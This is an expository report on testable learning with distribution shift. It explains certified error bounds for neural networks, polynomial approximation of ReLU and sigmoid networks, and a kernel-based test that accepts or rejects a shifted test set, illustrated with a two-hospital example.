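# Certified guarantees for neural networks under distribution shift

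## What a certified guarantee under distribution shift promises

Most of the theory about how accurate a trained model will be on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same source as its training examples. Distribution shift occurs when they don't. For example, a model trained at one hospital may be used at another where the patients are older or the scanners are a different make, and its error there can be very different from the error its developers measured. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) cites clinical studies of models for detecting pneumonia and skin cancer whose performance did not carry over to new settings.

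If labelled cases from the new distribution are available, anyone can run the model on them and count its mistakes. Often there are none, because outcomes take months to arrive or an expert has to assign each label by hand. Certified guarantees address this situation with an algorithm that takes labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled data from the new one. The algorithm returns either a predictor with a proven bound on its error on the new distribution, or nothing.

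### Two hospitals

Stavropoulos gives an example with two hospitals in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Hospital A has patient records and knows how each treatment turned out, while Hospital B has only records. The task is to use A's data to choose treatments at B. Let the outcome be the change in a health score after treatment, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The training distribution, D, generates the examples from A. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a patient's record as a list of d numbers and y is the outcome. The test distribution, D′, generates the same kind of pairs at B, but the learner receives only the records, never the outcomes. These records are draws from the marginal distribution of x under D′, written D′_x. The corresponding marginal of D is D_x.

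The error of a predictor h is the root mean squared difference between outcome and prediction:

error_D(h) = √ E[(y − h(x))²], with the average taken over D.

An error of 0.10 at hospital A therefore means that predictions typically miss the health score by about a tenth of a point, with large misses counting more than small ones. The same error measured at hospital B is error_D′(h), which is what matters to B's patients.

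How low an error can anyone reasonably demand? The answer depends on what the predictor competes against, so the theory fixes a class of neural networks in advance and measures two things about it. The first, opt, is the lowest error that any network in the class reaches at hospital A. The second, λ, is the lowest sum of the two errors that one single network reaches:

λ = min over f in the class of [error_D(f) + error_D′(f)].

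A small λ means that some network performs well at both hospitals. The learner can estimate opt from A's labelled records, but not λ, because one of the two terms in its sum depends on outcomes at B.

### The definition

Klivans and his co-authors introduced testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, for classification, where the predictor chooses between two labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to regression, where the output is a real number. Its definition uses an excess error ε and a failure probability δ, each between 0 and 1. The learner receives independent labelled examples from D and independent unlabelled inputs from D′_x. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor h. Two conditions must hold.

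- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then error_D′(h) ≤ opt + λ + ε.
- **Completeness.** If D_x and D′_x are the same, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to satisfy alone. A learner that always rejects is sound but useless, and completeness rules it out. Always accepting satisfies completeness but violates soundness once B's patients differ enough from A's. Completeness is a narrow requirement that covers only the case of identical inputs.

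Soundness limits the probability, over the random draw of the samples, that the learner accepts and its predictor misses the bound. This is different from the share of accepted predictors that miss the bound, which can be higher. For example, if δ = 0.01 and the learner accepts under a certain kind of shift in only 2% of runs, half of those accepted predictors could miss the bound without violating the definition.

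Now the numbers. Suppose these three networks are the ones that matter in the class.

| Network | Error at A | Error at B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first network gives opt = 0.10. The second has the lowest sum, so λ = 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27. If the learner accepts, its predictor has an error at B of at most 0.10 + 0.27 + ε = 0.37 + ε. The third network has by far the lowest error at B, but it does so poorly at A that it doesn't affect the bound, and nothing in A's data would lead a learner to it. So "near the best attainable" here is relative only to networks that do tolerably well at both A and B.

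The three terms add up because of the triangle inequality. The learner fits A's data about as well as the best network does, so its predictor h has an error of roughly 0.10 there. The second network has an error of 0.12 on the same data, so h and the second network differ by at most 0.22 in root mean square on A's patients. The test on the unlabelled records certifies that this difference grows by at most ε on B's patients. The second network has an error of 0.15 on B's outcomes, so h has an error of at most 0.22 + 0.15 + ε. The argument would fail for the plain mean square, which does not obey the triangle inequality.

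### When nothing has shifted

If the two hospitals are identical in every respect, including outcomes, every network has the same error at both. Each network's two errors therefore sum to twice its error at A, and the smallest such sum is λ = 2·opt. The bound becomes opt + 2·opt + ε = 3·opt + ε. With opt = 0.10, that is 0.30 + ε, whereas ordinary learning theory, which assumes no shift, gives 0.10 + ε for the same data.

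If B really is a copy of A, a learner that fits A's data to within ε of opt has an error of about opt at B too. The certified bound is higher by 2·opt because matching records do not guarantee matching outcomes, and the bound has to allow for outcomes that differ. When some network fits both hospitals perfectly, which learning theorists call the realizable case, opt and λ are both zero and the bound is just ε. The factor of three matters most where outcomes are noisy, because no predictor can remove the noise and so opt is large for every class of predictors.

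### Why λ has to be there

Suppose hospital A treats only adults and hospital B also treats children. Two networks can agree on every adult, and so fit A's records equally well, but disagree about children. B's unlabelled records include children but not their outcomes, so no number of them can show which network is right. But because the children's inputs differ from those in A's records, the learner may reject them, that is, decline to predict.

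The learner cannot reject when the inputs match. B's patients might be indistinguishable from A's in the records, while an unrecorded difference in care reverses the outcomes, so that patients who would have improved at A get worse at B. The learner receives the same kind of data as it would if B were a copy of A, so completeness requires it to accept, and it outputs the same predictor in both cases.

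Klivans and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for classification. Their theorem covers any input distribution and any class that contains the negation of each of its classifiers. Suppose a learner guaranteed a test error of at most (1 − 2η)·λ + ε, for some η between 0 and ½ and an ε below η/2. The proof compares two situations in which the learner receives the same data, with training and test inputs drawn from the same distribution. In the first, the training and test labels follow the same rule f, so λ is 0 and the learner's classifier must have test and training error of at most ε, which is less than η/2. In the second, every test label is flipped. Any classifier is then wrong about each input in either training or test, but not both, so λ is 1. The guarantee now allows a test error of at most 1 − 2η + ε, which means the training error must be at least 2η − ε, which is more than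 η. Since the learner cannot tell the two situations apart, its output cannot satisfy both requirements, and no such learner exists, however many samples it draws.

The argument is shorter when outputs are real numbers. Let A's outcomes follow a network f whose output has a root mean square of 0.3, and let B have the same inputs as A. If B's outcomes also follow f, opt and λ are zero, and the learner has to output a function within ε of f. If B's outcomes follow −f, any network's errors at A and B add up to at least 0.6, the distance between f and −f. f attains that sum, so λ is 0.6. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it still outputs a function within ε of f, and its error at B is at least 0.6 − ε. Therefore, no guarantee can put a factor smaller than 1 in front of λ. This construction doesn't limit the factor in front of opt, because opt is zero throughout.

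Klivans and colleagues call their own construction contrived, since its training data carry no information about the test labels and no learner could learn to predict them. It is contrived as a description of hospitals, but a theory that assumes nothing about how B's outcomes relate to A's must still cover it. The theory does this through λ, which keeps the bound true but makes it too large to be useful.

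### The older route through discrepancy

Work on this problem began about two decades before the neural-network result, in a field called domain adaptation, which usually used a distance between the two input distributions. Two classifiers from the class may disagree at different rates on A's patients and on B's. The discrepancy distance is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs in the class. For every classifier in the class, the test error is at most the training error plus the discrepancy distance plus λ.

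This inequality yields a kind of TDS learner. Klivans and colleagues note that one can fit the training data, measure the discrepancy on samples and accept only when it is of order ε, which gives an error of at most 2λ + ε. The bound for neural networks, opt + λ + ε, is no weaker in form, because opt never exceeds λ. The amount of data needed is not the obstacle, since Stavropoulos observes that the number of samples needed to estimate the discrepancy depends only on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how rich the class is.

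Deciding whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm. For real-valued networks, the natural version replaces the frequency of disagreement with the mean squared difference between two networks, and the gap must be maximised over both networks' weights together. This problem is nonconvex because weights in successive layers multiply one another and pass through nonlinear functions, so the gap can have many separate peaks. A gradient search climbs one peak and stops. If a higher peak exists elsewhere, the search underestimates the discrepancy, which is the more dangerous error because the learner would then accept where it should have rejected.

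Linear regression avoids this difficulty because the difference between two linear functions is also linear. The mean square of that difference is a quadratic form in the coefficients, so finding the largest gap is an eigenvalue problem that standard software can solve. Polynomials are also linear in their coefficients, which is why the certifiable algorithms replace the network with a polynomial.

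In TDS learning, the learner has to establish only that predictors in the class that agree on A's patients also agree on B's. This requires less than showing that D_x and D′_x are close as distributions. Testing closeness directly, without using the class, takes too much data in high dimensions. Stavropoulos points out that even testing whether a distribution is uniform takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

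### The networks in the benchmark

Both opt and λ are minima over a class of networks, so interpreting the guarantee requires knowing which networks the class contains. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider networks with t weight matrices W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ᵗ⁾ and an activation function σ, applied to each unit separately. The network computes f₁(x) = W⁽¹⁾x, then fᵢ(x) = W⁽ⁱ⁾σ(fᵢ₋₁(x)) for i = 2, …, t, and its output fₜ(x) is a single number. The depth t counts weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. The width k is the number of units in the first hidden layer.

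The activation must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that when its input changes by some amount, its output changes by at most L times that amount. The standard ReLU and sigmoid activations both qualify. The ReLU, max(0, z), replaces negative inputs with zero and has L = 1. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with a maximum slope of ¼, so its L is ¼. In the general Lipschitz case, each unit may have its own activation, unknown to the learner.

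Weights have limits too. The absolute values of all entries in the second and later matrices add up to at most W. The first matrix has a separate limit, and in the headline results the weights into each first-layer unit form a vector of length at most 1. A small example is

f(x) = 0.5·σ(w₁·x) − 0.3·σ(w₂·x), with w₁ and w₂ of length 1.

It has t = 2, k = 2 and needs W = 0.8. Because W bounds a sum over individual weights, it rises quickly with network size. A hidden layer of 1,000 units feeding a single output with weights of 0.03 needs W = 30. Adding a second hidden layer of 1,000 units between that layer and the output, also with weights of 0.03, adds a million weights and raises the sum to 30,030.

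A richer class can only lower opt and λ, which tightens the bound, but it increases the learner's running time. The algorithms output a polynomial or a kernel predictor (a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples), with values clipped to the range of the outcomes. This predictor is not a member of the class of networks, which serves only as the standard of comparison.

### From two labels to real numbers

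Every efficient TDS learner before this one was for classification. Klivans and colleagues covered halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, as well as intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small Boolean formulas. They assumed that the training inputs came from a well-understood distribution, in most cases Gaussian or uniform over the corners of a cube. Their error bounds had the same terms with larger constants. For several of these classes, the proven bound is 32λ plus a term of order ε. If λ is 0.04, 32λ is already greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the error rate.

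A classifier jumps from one label to the other at its boundary, so a slight uncertainty about where the boundary lies makes the labels of many patients uncertain if they sit close to it. Earlier work therefore had to assume that the training inputs do not crowd into thin slabs (anti-concentration), as well as that extreme inputs are rare. A Lipschitz network with real-valued outputs has no such jump, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues could drop the anti-concentration assumption. For unbounded inputs, they assume only that the tails of D_x are strictly subexponential, meaning that in every direction the probability of a value beyond s falls at least as fast as exp(−C·s^(1+γ)) for some γ above 0.

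Predicting real values adds a new difficulty because a single prediction can be wrong by any amount, and that amount is then squared. In classification, a misclassified patient counts as one mistake, however badly the classifier misjudged the case. If one patient in a million has an outcome 1,000 units away from the prediction, that patient alone adds 1,000² / 1,000,000 = 1 to the mean squared error, but a sample of 10,000 records will almost certainly not include such a patient. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore assume that outcomes at both hospitals are bounded, the only condition they impose on D′.

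## Replacing a network with bounded weights by a polynomial

Checking whether networks that nearly agree on hospital A's patients also nearly agree on hospital B's is a hard search problem. For polynomials, the same check only requires comparing averages over the two sets of records. The first step is therefore to prove that every network in the class is close to a polynomial of limited degree, where the degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term. The learner then works only with polynomials.

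### What polynomials make easy

Polynomials are easier to fit than neural networks. For example, suppose two patients have a single input each, x = 1 and x = −1, both have outcome 1, and the model is one ReLU, max(0, w·x). With w = 1, the predictions are 1 and 0, so the squared errors add up to 1. By symmetry, w = −1 also gives 1. But at w = 0, both predictions are 0 and the total is 2. The error therefore has two separate local minima, and with many weights there can be a great many.

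A polynomial a + bx + cx² is linear in a, b and c, so its squared error is a convex function of them. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and ordinary least squares finds one. In *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016) replaced the nonconvex fit of a ReLU with a convex fit over polynomials, for data without distribution shift.

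The other advantage concerns the unlabelled records. The average square of the same polynomial is

E[(a + bx + cx²)²] = a² + 2ab·E[x] + (b² + 2ac)·E[x²] + 2bc·E[x³] + c²·E[x⁴].

The averages E[x], E[x²] and so on are moments of the input distribution. With several inputs, they include averages of products, such as age times blood pressure. The formula doesn't involve outcomes, so hospital B's records are enough to estimate it.

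The difference between two polynomials of degree ℓ is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, so the moments up to order 2ℓ at either hospital determine the mean squared difference between the two polynomials there. If the two hospitals' moments match closely enough, polynomials that nearly agree at A also nearly agree at B. This holds even when one of them is the polynomial that approximates the network behind λ, and the learner never has to find that polynomial. Larger coefficients require a closer match between the moments, so the theory has to bound the coefficients as well as the degree.

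### Uniform approximation

A polynomial p is a uniform approximation to a network f, with error ε and radius R, if

|p(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ R,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. A small average error at hospital A would not be enough, because B's patients might all lie where the polynomial fits worst. With the uniform bound, replacing f by p changes the root mean squared error at either hospital by at most ε, whatever D′_x is, as long as the inputs stay inside the ball.

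Earlier work on classifiers relied instead on sandwiching polynomials, a pair that lie below and above the classifier at every input, with a small average gap between them under a reference distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that no direct relationship is known between sandwiching and uniform approximation. Uniform approximation fails for classifiers because polynomials, like Lipschitz networks, are continuous, while a classifier's label jumps from 0 to 1. At the jump, any polynomial is off by at least ½ on one side of the boundary or the other.

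The sandwiching inequalities hold everywhere, but a uniform approximation generally holds only inside a ball, because a nonconstant polynomial grows without limit in some direction while the output of a sigmoid network stays bounded. If the inputs are bounded, a single ball contains them all. Otherwise, the moment test has to control the error outside the ball.

### How fast a network's output can change

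The polynomial degree needed to approximate a network depends on how sharply the network's output can change. Let ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ be the length of the longest weight vector into any first-layer unit, and suppose the input changes from x to x + u.

The weighted sum at each first-layer unit then changes by at most ‖W⁽¹⁾‖·‖u‖. There are k such changes, and together they form a vector of length at most √k·‖W⁽¹⁾‖·‖u‖. The activation multiplies each change by at most L, and so the length of the vector by at most L. The next weight matrix multiplies the length by at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most W. These last two steps occur once for each of the t − 1 matrices after the first, so the whole network is Lipschitz with constant

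√k·‖W⁽¹⁾‖·(WL)^(t−1).

For the small ReLU network f(x) = 0.5·σ(w₁·x) − 0.3·σ(w₂·x), the formula gives √2 · 0.8 ≈ 1.13, slightly more than the 0.8 obtained by adding the two units' changes directly.

With more layers, the formula can give a far larger constant than necessary. For the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, weights of 0.03 after the first layer and W = 30,030, it gives √1,000 · 30,030², or about 29 billion, if the weight vector into each first-layer unit has length 1. But a matrix lengthens a vector by at most a factor equal to the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is 30 for the second matrix and 0.95 for the third. Using these values in the same argument gives a constant of 900.

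The formula gives such a high value because it has to cover every network with the same W. One such network puts half of the total on a single weight in the second matrix and half on a single weight in the third, so it can multiply a change by (W/2)², or about 225 million. A bound on the sum of the weights does not distinguish this network from others with the same total.

### From the Lipschitz constant to the degree

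Jackson's theorem uses a limit on how fast a function changes to bound the degree of polynomial needed to approximate it. Newman and Shapiro published a version for several variables in 1964. In their version, for any continuous function g on the unit ball in k dimensions and each degree ℓ, some polynomial of degree ℓ is within C·ω(k/ℓ) of g everywhere in the ball. Here C is a fixed constant, and ω(s) is the largest difference between the values of g at two points no more than s apart.

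If f has Lipschitz constant G on a ball of radius R, then f(Ry) has Lipschitz constant GR on the unit ball. Its modulus of continuity ω(s) is at most GRs, so the error is at most C·GRk/ℓ, which is at most ε when ℓ ≥ C·GRk/ε.

The k in this formula is the number of first-layer units, even though the patient's record has d entries. The network's output depends on the record only through k weighted sums, so it is really a function of k variables. A network with five first-layer units counts as a function of five variables even if each record has 10,000 entries. Substituting the Lipschitz constant for G gives the degree that Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove for Lipschitz networks:

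ℓ = O(‖W⁽¹⁾‖·(WL)^(t−1)·R·k√k/ε),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. Of the k√k, the factor k comes from Jackson's theorem and the √k from the first layer. Halving ε doubles the degree, and another layer multiplies it by WL even if W stays the same.

### A single ReLU

For one ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, the constant is known. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2, the task is to approximate |x|. The best polynomial of degree 2 is x² + 1/8, which is never more than 1/8 away. Substituting it for |x| gives

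max(0, x) ≈ 0.0625 + 0.5x + 0.5x²,

with an error of at most 0.0625. The largest errors occur at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, with alternating signs.

In 1914, Sergei Bernstein showed that the error of the best degree-n polynomial approximation to |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 approaches β/n as n grows. Later computations put β at about 0.2802. The error for the ReLU is half as large, about 0.14/n, so an error of 0.01 takes about degree 14 and an error of 0.001 takes about degree 140. On the interval from −R to R, the same error takes a degree R times as large.

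The degree grows like 1/ε because |x| has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. In the middle of the interval, the slope of a polynomial of degree n can change only at a rate of roughly n, so the change from −1 to 1 takes a stretch of width about 1/n. Over that stretch, the polynomial rounds off the corner, with an error of order 1/n. Goel and colleagues note that the degree from Jackson's theorem is essentially the lowest possible for the ReLU.

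### Smooth activations

The sigmoid has no kink, and its approximation error falls by a constant factor with each added degree. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) approximated it with Chebyshev polynomials, whose values stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit them with the bound used here, that degree O(R·log(R/ε)) is enough for error ε on the interval from −R to R.

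The logarithm comes from the behaviour of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) at complex numbers. The function is defined at every real z, and the nearest points to the real line where it is undefined are z = ±πi, where the denominator is zero. The further these points lie from the interval, relative to its length, the faster the Chebyshev coefficients shrink. On [−1, 1] they shrink by a factor of about 6.4 per degree, and on [−10, 10] by about 1.36. For large R the factor is about 1 + π/R, so the degree needed grows like R times log(1/ε).

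| Interval | Error allowed | Degree for the ReLU | Degree for the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.01 | 14 | 1 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.01 | 140 | 13 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.000001 | about 140,000 | 7 |

Part of the sigmoid's advantage on the short interval is that it is almost straight between −1 and 1, so the line 0.5 + 0.236x stays within 0.005 of it. The more important difference is how slowly the degree rises as the permitted error shrinks, as the last row shows.

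### Composing the layers

Applying Jackson's theorem to a whole sigmoid network would lose this advantage, because the theorem uses only the Lipschitz constant. The alternative is to replace each sigmoid with a polynomial and keep the weights. Zhang, Lee and Jordan composed smooth activations in this way in *L1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (2016), and Goel and colleagues generalised the technique to ReLU networks. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) uses a similar construction, called a "shadow network", for networks with random weights.

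The construction starts with p₁(x) = W⁽¹⁾x, which is exact. Each later layer is pᵢ(x) = W⁽ⁱ⁾qᵢ₋₁(pᵢ₋₁(x)), where the polynomial qᵢ₋₁ approximates the sigmoid to within ε/(2W)^t. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show by induction that the error after layer i is at most ε/(2W)^(t−i), so the error at the output is at most ε.

At each step, the new polynomial's own error adds to the error from the layer below. The sigmoid does not enlarge the error from below because its slope never exceeds ¼. The weights multiply each error by at most W. When W is at least 1, each error accounts for at most half of the error allowed at the next layer.

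Every qᵢ must be accurate over the whole range of values it can receive. The first-layer sums can be as large as R·‖W⁽¹⁾‖, so the degree of q₁ grows with R. R does not affect the later polynomials, because a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1 and the weighted sums in later layers therefore cannot exceed W in absolute value. A range from −2W to 2W leaves room for the approximation errors.

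For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers, W = 5 and ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ = 1, with inputs of length up to R = 10 and ε = 0.01. Each sigmoid polynomial may be off by up to 0.01/10³ = 0.00001, and both must cover the interval from −10 to 10. Degree 35 is enough for each, so the composition has degree 35 · 35 = 1,225. If R doubles to 20, the first polynomial's degree rises to 71 and the second's stays at 35, so the composition has degree 2,485. If the first layer's outputs grew in proportion to its inputs, as a ReLU's do, the second interval would also double and the composition's degree would roughly quadruple.

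In general, the degrees multiply to

ℓ = O(R·log R·‖W⁽¹⁾‖·W^(t−2)·(t·log(W/ε))^(t−1)).

This is linear in R apart from the logarithm, as the moment test for unbounded inputs requires. Goel and colleagues' analysis treats R as a constant and does not directly give this linear dependence, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues modified the analysis.

The width k does not appear in the formula because every replacement is a polynomial in one variable. For the same example with 100 first-layer units, the bound from Jackson's theorem would be about 1.6 million even if its constant were 1. For ReLU networks, composing layers is worse, since each layer would contribute a factor of 1/ε to the degree, while applying Jackson's theorem to the whole network gives only one such factor.

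### Polynomials as vectors

A polynomial of degree 14 in 100 inputs has about 3 × 10¹⁷ coefficients, far too many to store. Kernels avoid writing them down. The multinomial kernel, which Goel and colleagues defined, is

MK_ℓ(x, x′) = 1 + (x·x′) + (x·x′)² + … + (x·x′)^ℓ.

This is the inner product of two long vectors ψ(x) and ψ(x′). The vector ψ(x) has one entry for every ordered product of up to ℓ inputs. With two inputs and ℓ = 2, it is

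ψ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²).

A vector v of coefficients for these entries then represents a polynomial whose value at x is the inner product ⟨v, ψ(x)⟩. Several vectors can represent the same polynomial, because the coefficient of x₁x₂ can be split in any way between the fifth and sixth entries.

Two constants bound the size of these vectors. For every network in the class, there must be a vector v with squared norm ⟨v, v⟩ ≤ B whose polynomial is within ε of the network throughout the ball of radius R. A is the maximum of the kernel K(x, x) over that ball.

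For one ReLU, the polynomial has the form β₀ + β₁(w·x) + … + β_ℓ(w·x)^ℓ. When it is expanded into ordered products of the entries of x, the squared norm of its coefficients is the sum of βⱼ²·‖w‖^(2j). If w has length 1, this is the sum of the βⱼ². For the degree-2 polynomial above, it is 0.0625² + 0.5² + 0.5² ≈ 0.504, regardless of how many entries the record has.

At higher degrees the coefficients are much larger, because large terms of opposite sign have to cancel. Goel and colleagues give a crude bound of (ℓ + 1)·(4e)^(2ℓ) on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is about 10³⁰ at degree 14. Chebyshev polynomials have the largest possible coefficients among polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval, and using their coefficients lowers the bound to about 4 × 10⁹. The bound still grows exponentially with the degree. An earlier kernel, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues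 used for infinite power series, would have made the norm bound larger by a further factor of 2^ℓ.

A depends strongly on the radius R. On the unit ball, A is ℓ + 1, or 15 at degree 14. If R is 2, A is 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁴, about 358 million. Inputs therefore need sensible scaling before the method is applied, but dividing them by some factor means multiplying the first-layer weights by the same factor to keep the network's outputs the same.

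By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the value of a polynomial with squared norm at most B is at most √(AB) in the ball. For a ReLU on the unit ball, with the sharper value of B, this limit is about 245,000, while the outcomes lie between −1 and 1. The fitted polynomial might therefore be very wrong at an unusual record, so the learner clips its predictions to the range of the outcomes. A and B also determine how many records the kernel test needs.

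For a network with k first-layer units, the polynomial has k variables. Substituting the k weighted sums for these variables can multiply the squared norm by up to (k + 1)^ℓ. Together with a general bound on the coefficients, this gives B = (k + ℓ)^O(ℓ).

### The composed kernel

Sigmoid networks use a kernel with the same layered structure as the approximation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from the ordinary inner product x·x′ and apply the multinomial formula repeatedly, with degree ℓ₁ the first time, ℓ₂ the second time, and so on:

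MK⁽ⁱ⁾(x, x′) = 1 + MK⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾(x, x′) + … + MK⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾(x, x′)^(ℓᵢ).

If x·x′ = 0.5 and both degrees are 2, the first step gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the second gives 1 + 1.75 + 1.75² ≈ 5.81. These few operations avoid explicitly computing an inner product over all the features of a degree-4 polynomial.

The norm bound also builds up layer by layer. Suppose a vector v represents the input to some unit, and the unit's polynomial has coefficients βₙ. The unit's output then has a representation with squared norm equal to the sum of βₙ²·‖v‖^(2n), which is the same calculation as for a single ReLU but with v in place of w. The next layer's weights multiply the norm by at most W. Each layer therefore raises the previous norm to the power of its polynomial's degree, so the exponents multiply from layer to layer.

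Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bounds are as follows when the weight vectors into the first layer have length at most 1.

| Class | Degree ℓ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReLU | O(R/ε) | 2^O(ℓ) | (2R)^O(ℓ) |
| L-Lipschitz networks | O((WL)^(t−1)·R·k√k/ε) | (k + ℓ)^O(ℓ) | (2R)^O(ℓ) |
| Sigmoid networks | O(R·log R·W^(t−2)·(t·log(W/ε))^(t−1)) | 2^O(ℓ)·W^O((W·t·log(W/ε))^(t−2)) | (2R)^O(2^t·ℓ) |

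Composition lowers the bound on B and removes its dependence on the width, but it raises A. On the unit ball, a plain kernel of degree 196 has A = 197. Composing two kernels of degree 14 covers polynomials of the same total degree, but the largest value of the composed kernel is 1 + 15 + 15² + … + 15¹⁴, about 3 × 10¹⁶.

A network with a single hidden layer of sigmoids requires no composition of polynomials, so ℓ is proportional to log(W/ε) when R is fixed. A and B are then both bounded by fixed powers of W/ε, and halving ε multiplies these bounds by a constant. For a single ReLU, halving ε doubles the degree and roughly squares the bound on B.

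## The kernel test for bounded inputs

If all of hospital A's records lie in a ball of known radius, every network in the class is within ε of a polynomial throughout that ball. The learner must still fit a polynomial to A's outcomes and check that polynomials that nearly agree on A's patients also nearly agree on B's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do both with kernels in their Algorithm 1.

Kernels were already familiar in domain adaptation. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) used the discrepancy between two samples to bound the test error of kernel ridge regression, which is least squares over kernel predictors with a penalty on large coefficients. Algorithm 1 instead uses kernels to decide whether to accept.

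### Why the obvious test is too large

Let ψ(x) list the products of up to ℓ inputs, so that a polynomial with coefficient vector v has the value ⟨v, ψ(x)⟩. If the coefficients of two polynomials differ by v, their mean squared difference at hospital A is

E[⟨v, ψ(x)⟩²] = vᵀΨv,

where the matrix Ψ contains the average, over A's patients, of every product of two entries of ψ(x). This is a covariance matrix except that nobody has subtracted the means. The obvious test estimates the matrix at both hospitals and looks for a v that makes the value at B much larger than the value at A.

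With 100 inputs and degree 2, there are 5,151 distinct monomials, so the test is practical. At degree 14, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ monomials, and the matrix has about 10³⁵ entries.

Besides storage, the learner needs at least as many records from A as there are monomials. With fewer, some polynomials are zero at every sampled patient from A, but most of these are not zero at a new patient, even one from A. The ratio between the two hospitals would then be infinite, and the learner would reject an exact copy of A. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the approach is efficient only for linear kernels, where the features are the inputs themselves.

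### Predictors built from stored patients

A kernel predictor has one coefficient for each stored patient z:

p(x) = Σ a_z·K(z, x), where K(z, x) = ⟨ψ(z), ψ(x)⟩.

It is a polynomial whose coefficient vector is Σ a_z·ψ(z). Its squared norm is Σ a_z·a_w·K(z, w), summed over all pairs of stored patients. The learner can therefore compute both the predictions and the norm from kernel values, without writing down ψ.

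Only some polynomials have this form, but by the representer theorem, they can match the values of any polynomial at the stored patients. Any polynomial's coefficient vector v is the sum of a linear combination of the vectors ψ(z) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has zero inner product with every ψ(z), so dropping it leaves the polynomial's values at the stored patients unchanged. Dropping it also cannot increase the norm.

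For example, suppose there is a single input and K(z, x) = 1 + zx, so ψ(x) = (1, x). The polynomial 2x has coefficient vector (0, 2) and squared norm 4. If the only stored patient has z = 1, projecting (0, 2) onto ψ(1) = (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which is the polynomial 1 + x with squared norm 2. Both polynomials equal 2 at x = 1, but at x = −1, 2x is −2 and 1 + x is 0.

The disagreement at −1 explains why the learner has to store patients from both hospitals. Let f* be the network that attains λ, the lowest sum of errors at A and B. If the learner stored only A's patients, some kernel predictor would be close to f* on those patients but might be far from f* on B's. If it stores patients from both, one kernel predictor is close to f* on both sets.

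Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the stored records reference examples. With m from each hospital, they define a reference feature map

φ(x) = (K(x, z)) for each of the 2m reference patients z.

The new features, φ(x), are a patient's similarities to the reference patients. Every kernel predictor over these patients is linear in φ(x), so the test can compare matrices with 2m rows and columns, however many monomials ψ contains.

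### The algorithm in order

The learner receives the constants A, B, R and M in advance. A is the largest value of K(x, x) in the ball of radius R, B bounds the squared norm of the polynomials that approximate the networks, and all outcomes lie between −M and M. The learner also receives ε, δ and the constants C and ℓ, which describe the training inputs.

1. It draws m labelled records from A (the set S) and m unlabelled records from B (the set S′). If any record in S′ lies outside the ball, it rejects.
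2. It fits a kernel predictor p̂ to the outcomes in S by least squares. The predictor uses only the patients in S and its squared norm may not exceed B.
3. It draws N new unlabelled records from each hospital, called verification examples (V from A and V′ from B). It rejects if any record in V′ lies outside the ball.
4. It computes two matrices with 2m rows and columns. Φ̂ contains the average over V of K(x, z)·K(x, w) for every pair of reference patients z and w, and Φ̂′ contains the same averages over V′.
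5. It finds ρ, the largest value of aᵀΦ̂′a among all vectors a with aᵀΦ̂a ≤ 1.
6. If ρ is above 1 + τ, where τ = ε²/(50AB), it rejects. Otherwise it accepts and outputs h, which is p̂ with its values clipped to the range from −M to M.

The original paper uses ρ for the ratio in the algorithm but for the ratio's excess over 1 in the proof. This report uses ρ only for the ratio and τ for the permitted excess, so the learner accepts when ρ ≤ 1 + τ.

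The fit in step 2 doesn't use B's records. It is a convex problem because each prediction is linear in the coefficients and the bound on the norm confines them to a convex region. Goel and colleagues used this kind of kernel fit, with clipping, to learn networks without distribution shift, and it works for any distribution of inputs on the unit ball.

A single record outside the ball makes the learner reject all of hospital B. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this is typical of TDS learning, where the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set and can't set aside individual inputs. The ball checks never cause a rejection when B is a copy of A, because all of A's records lie inside the ball.

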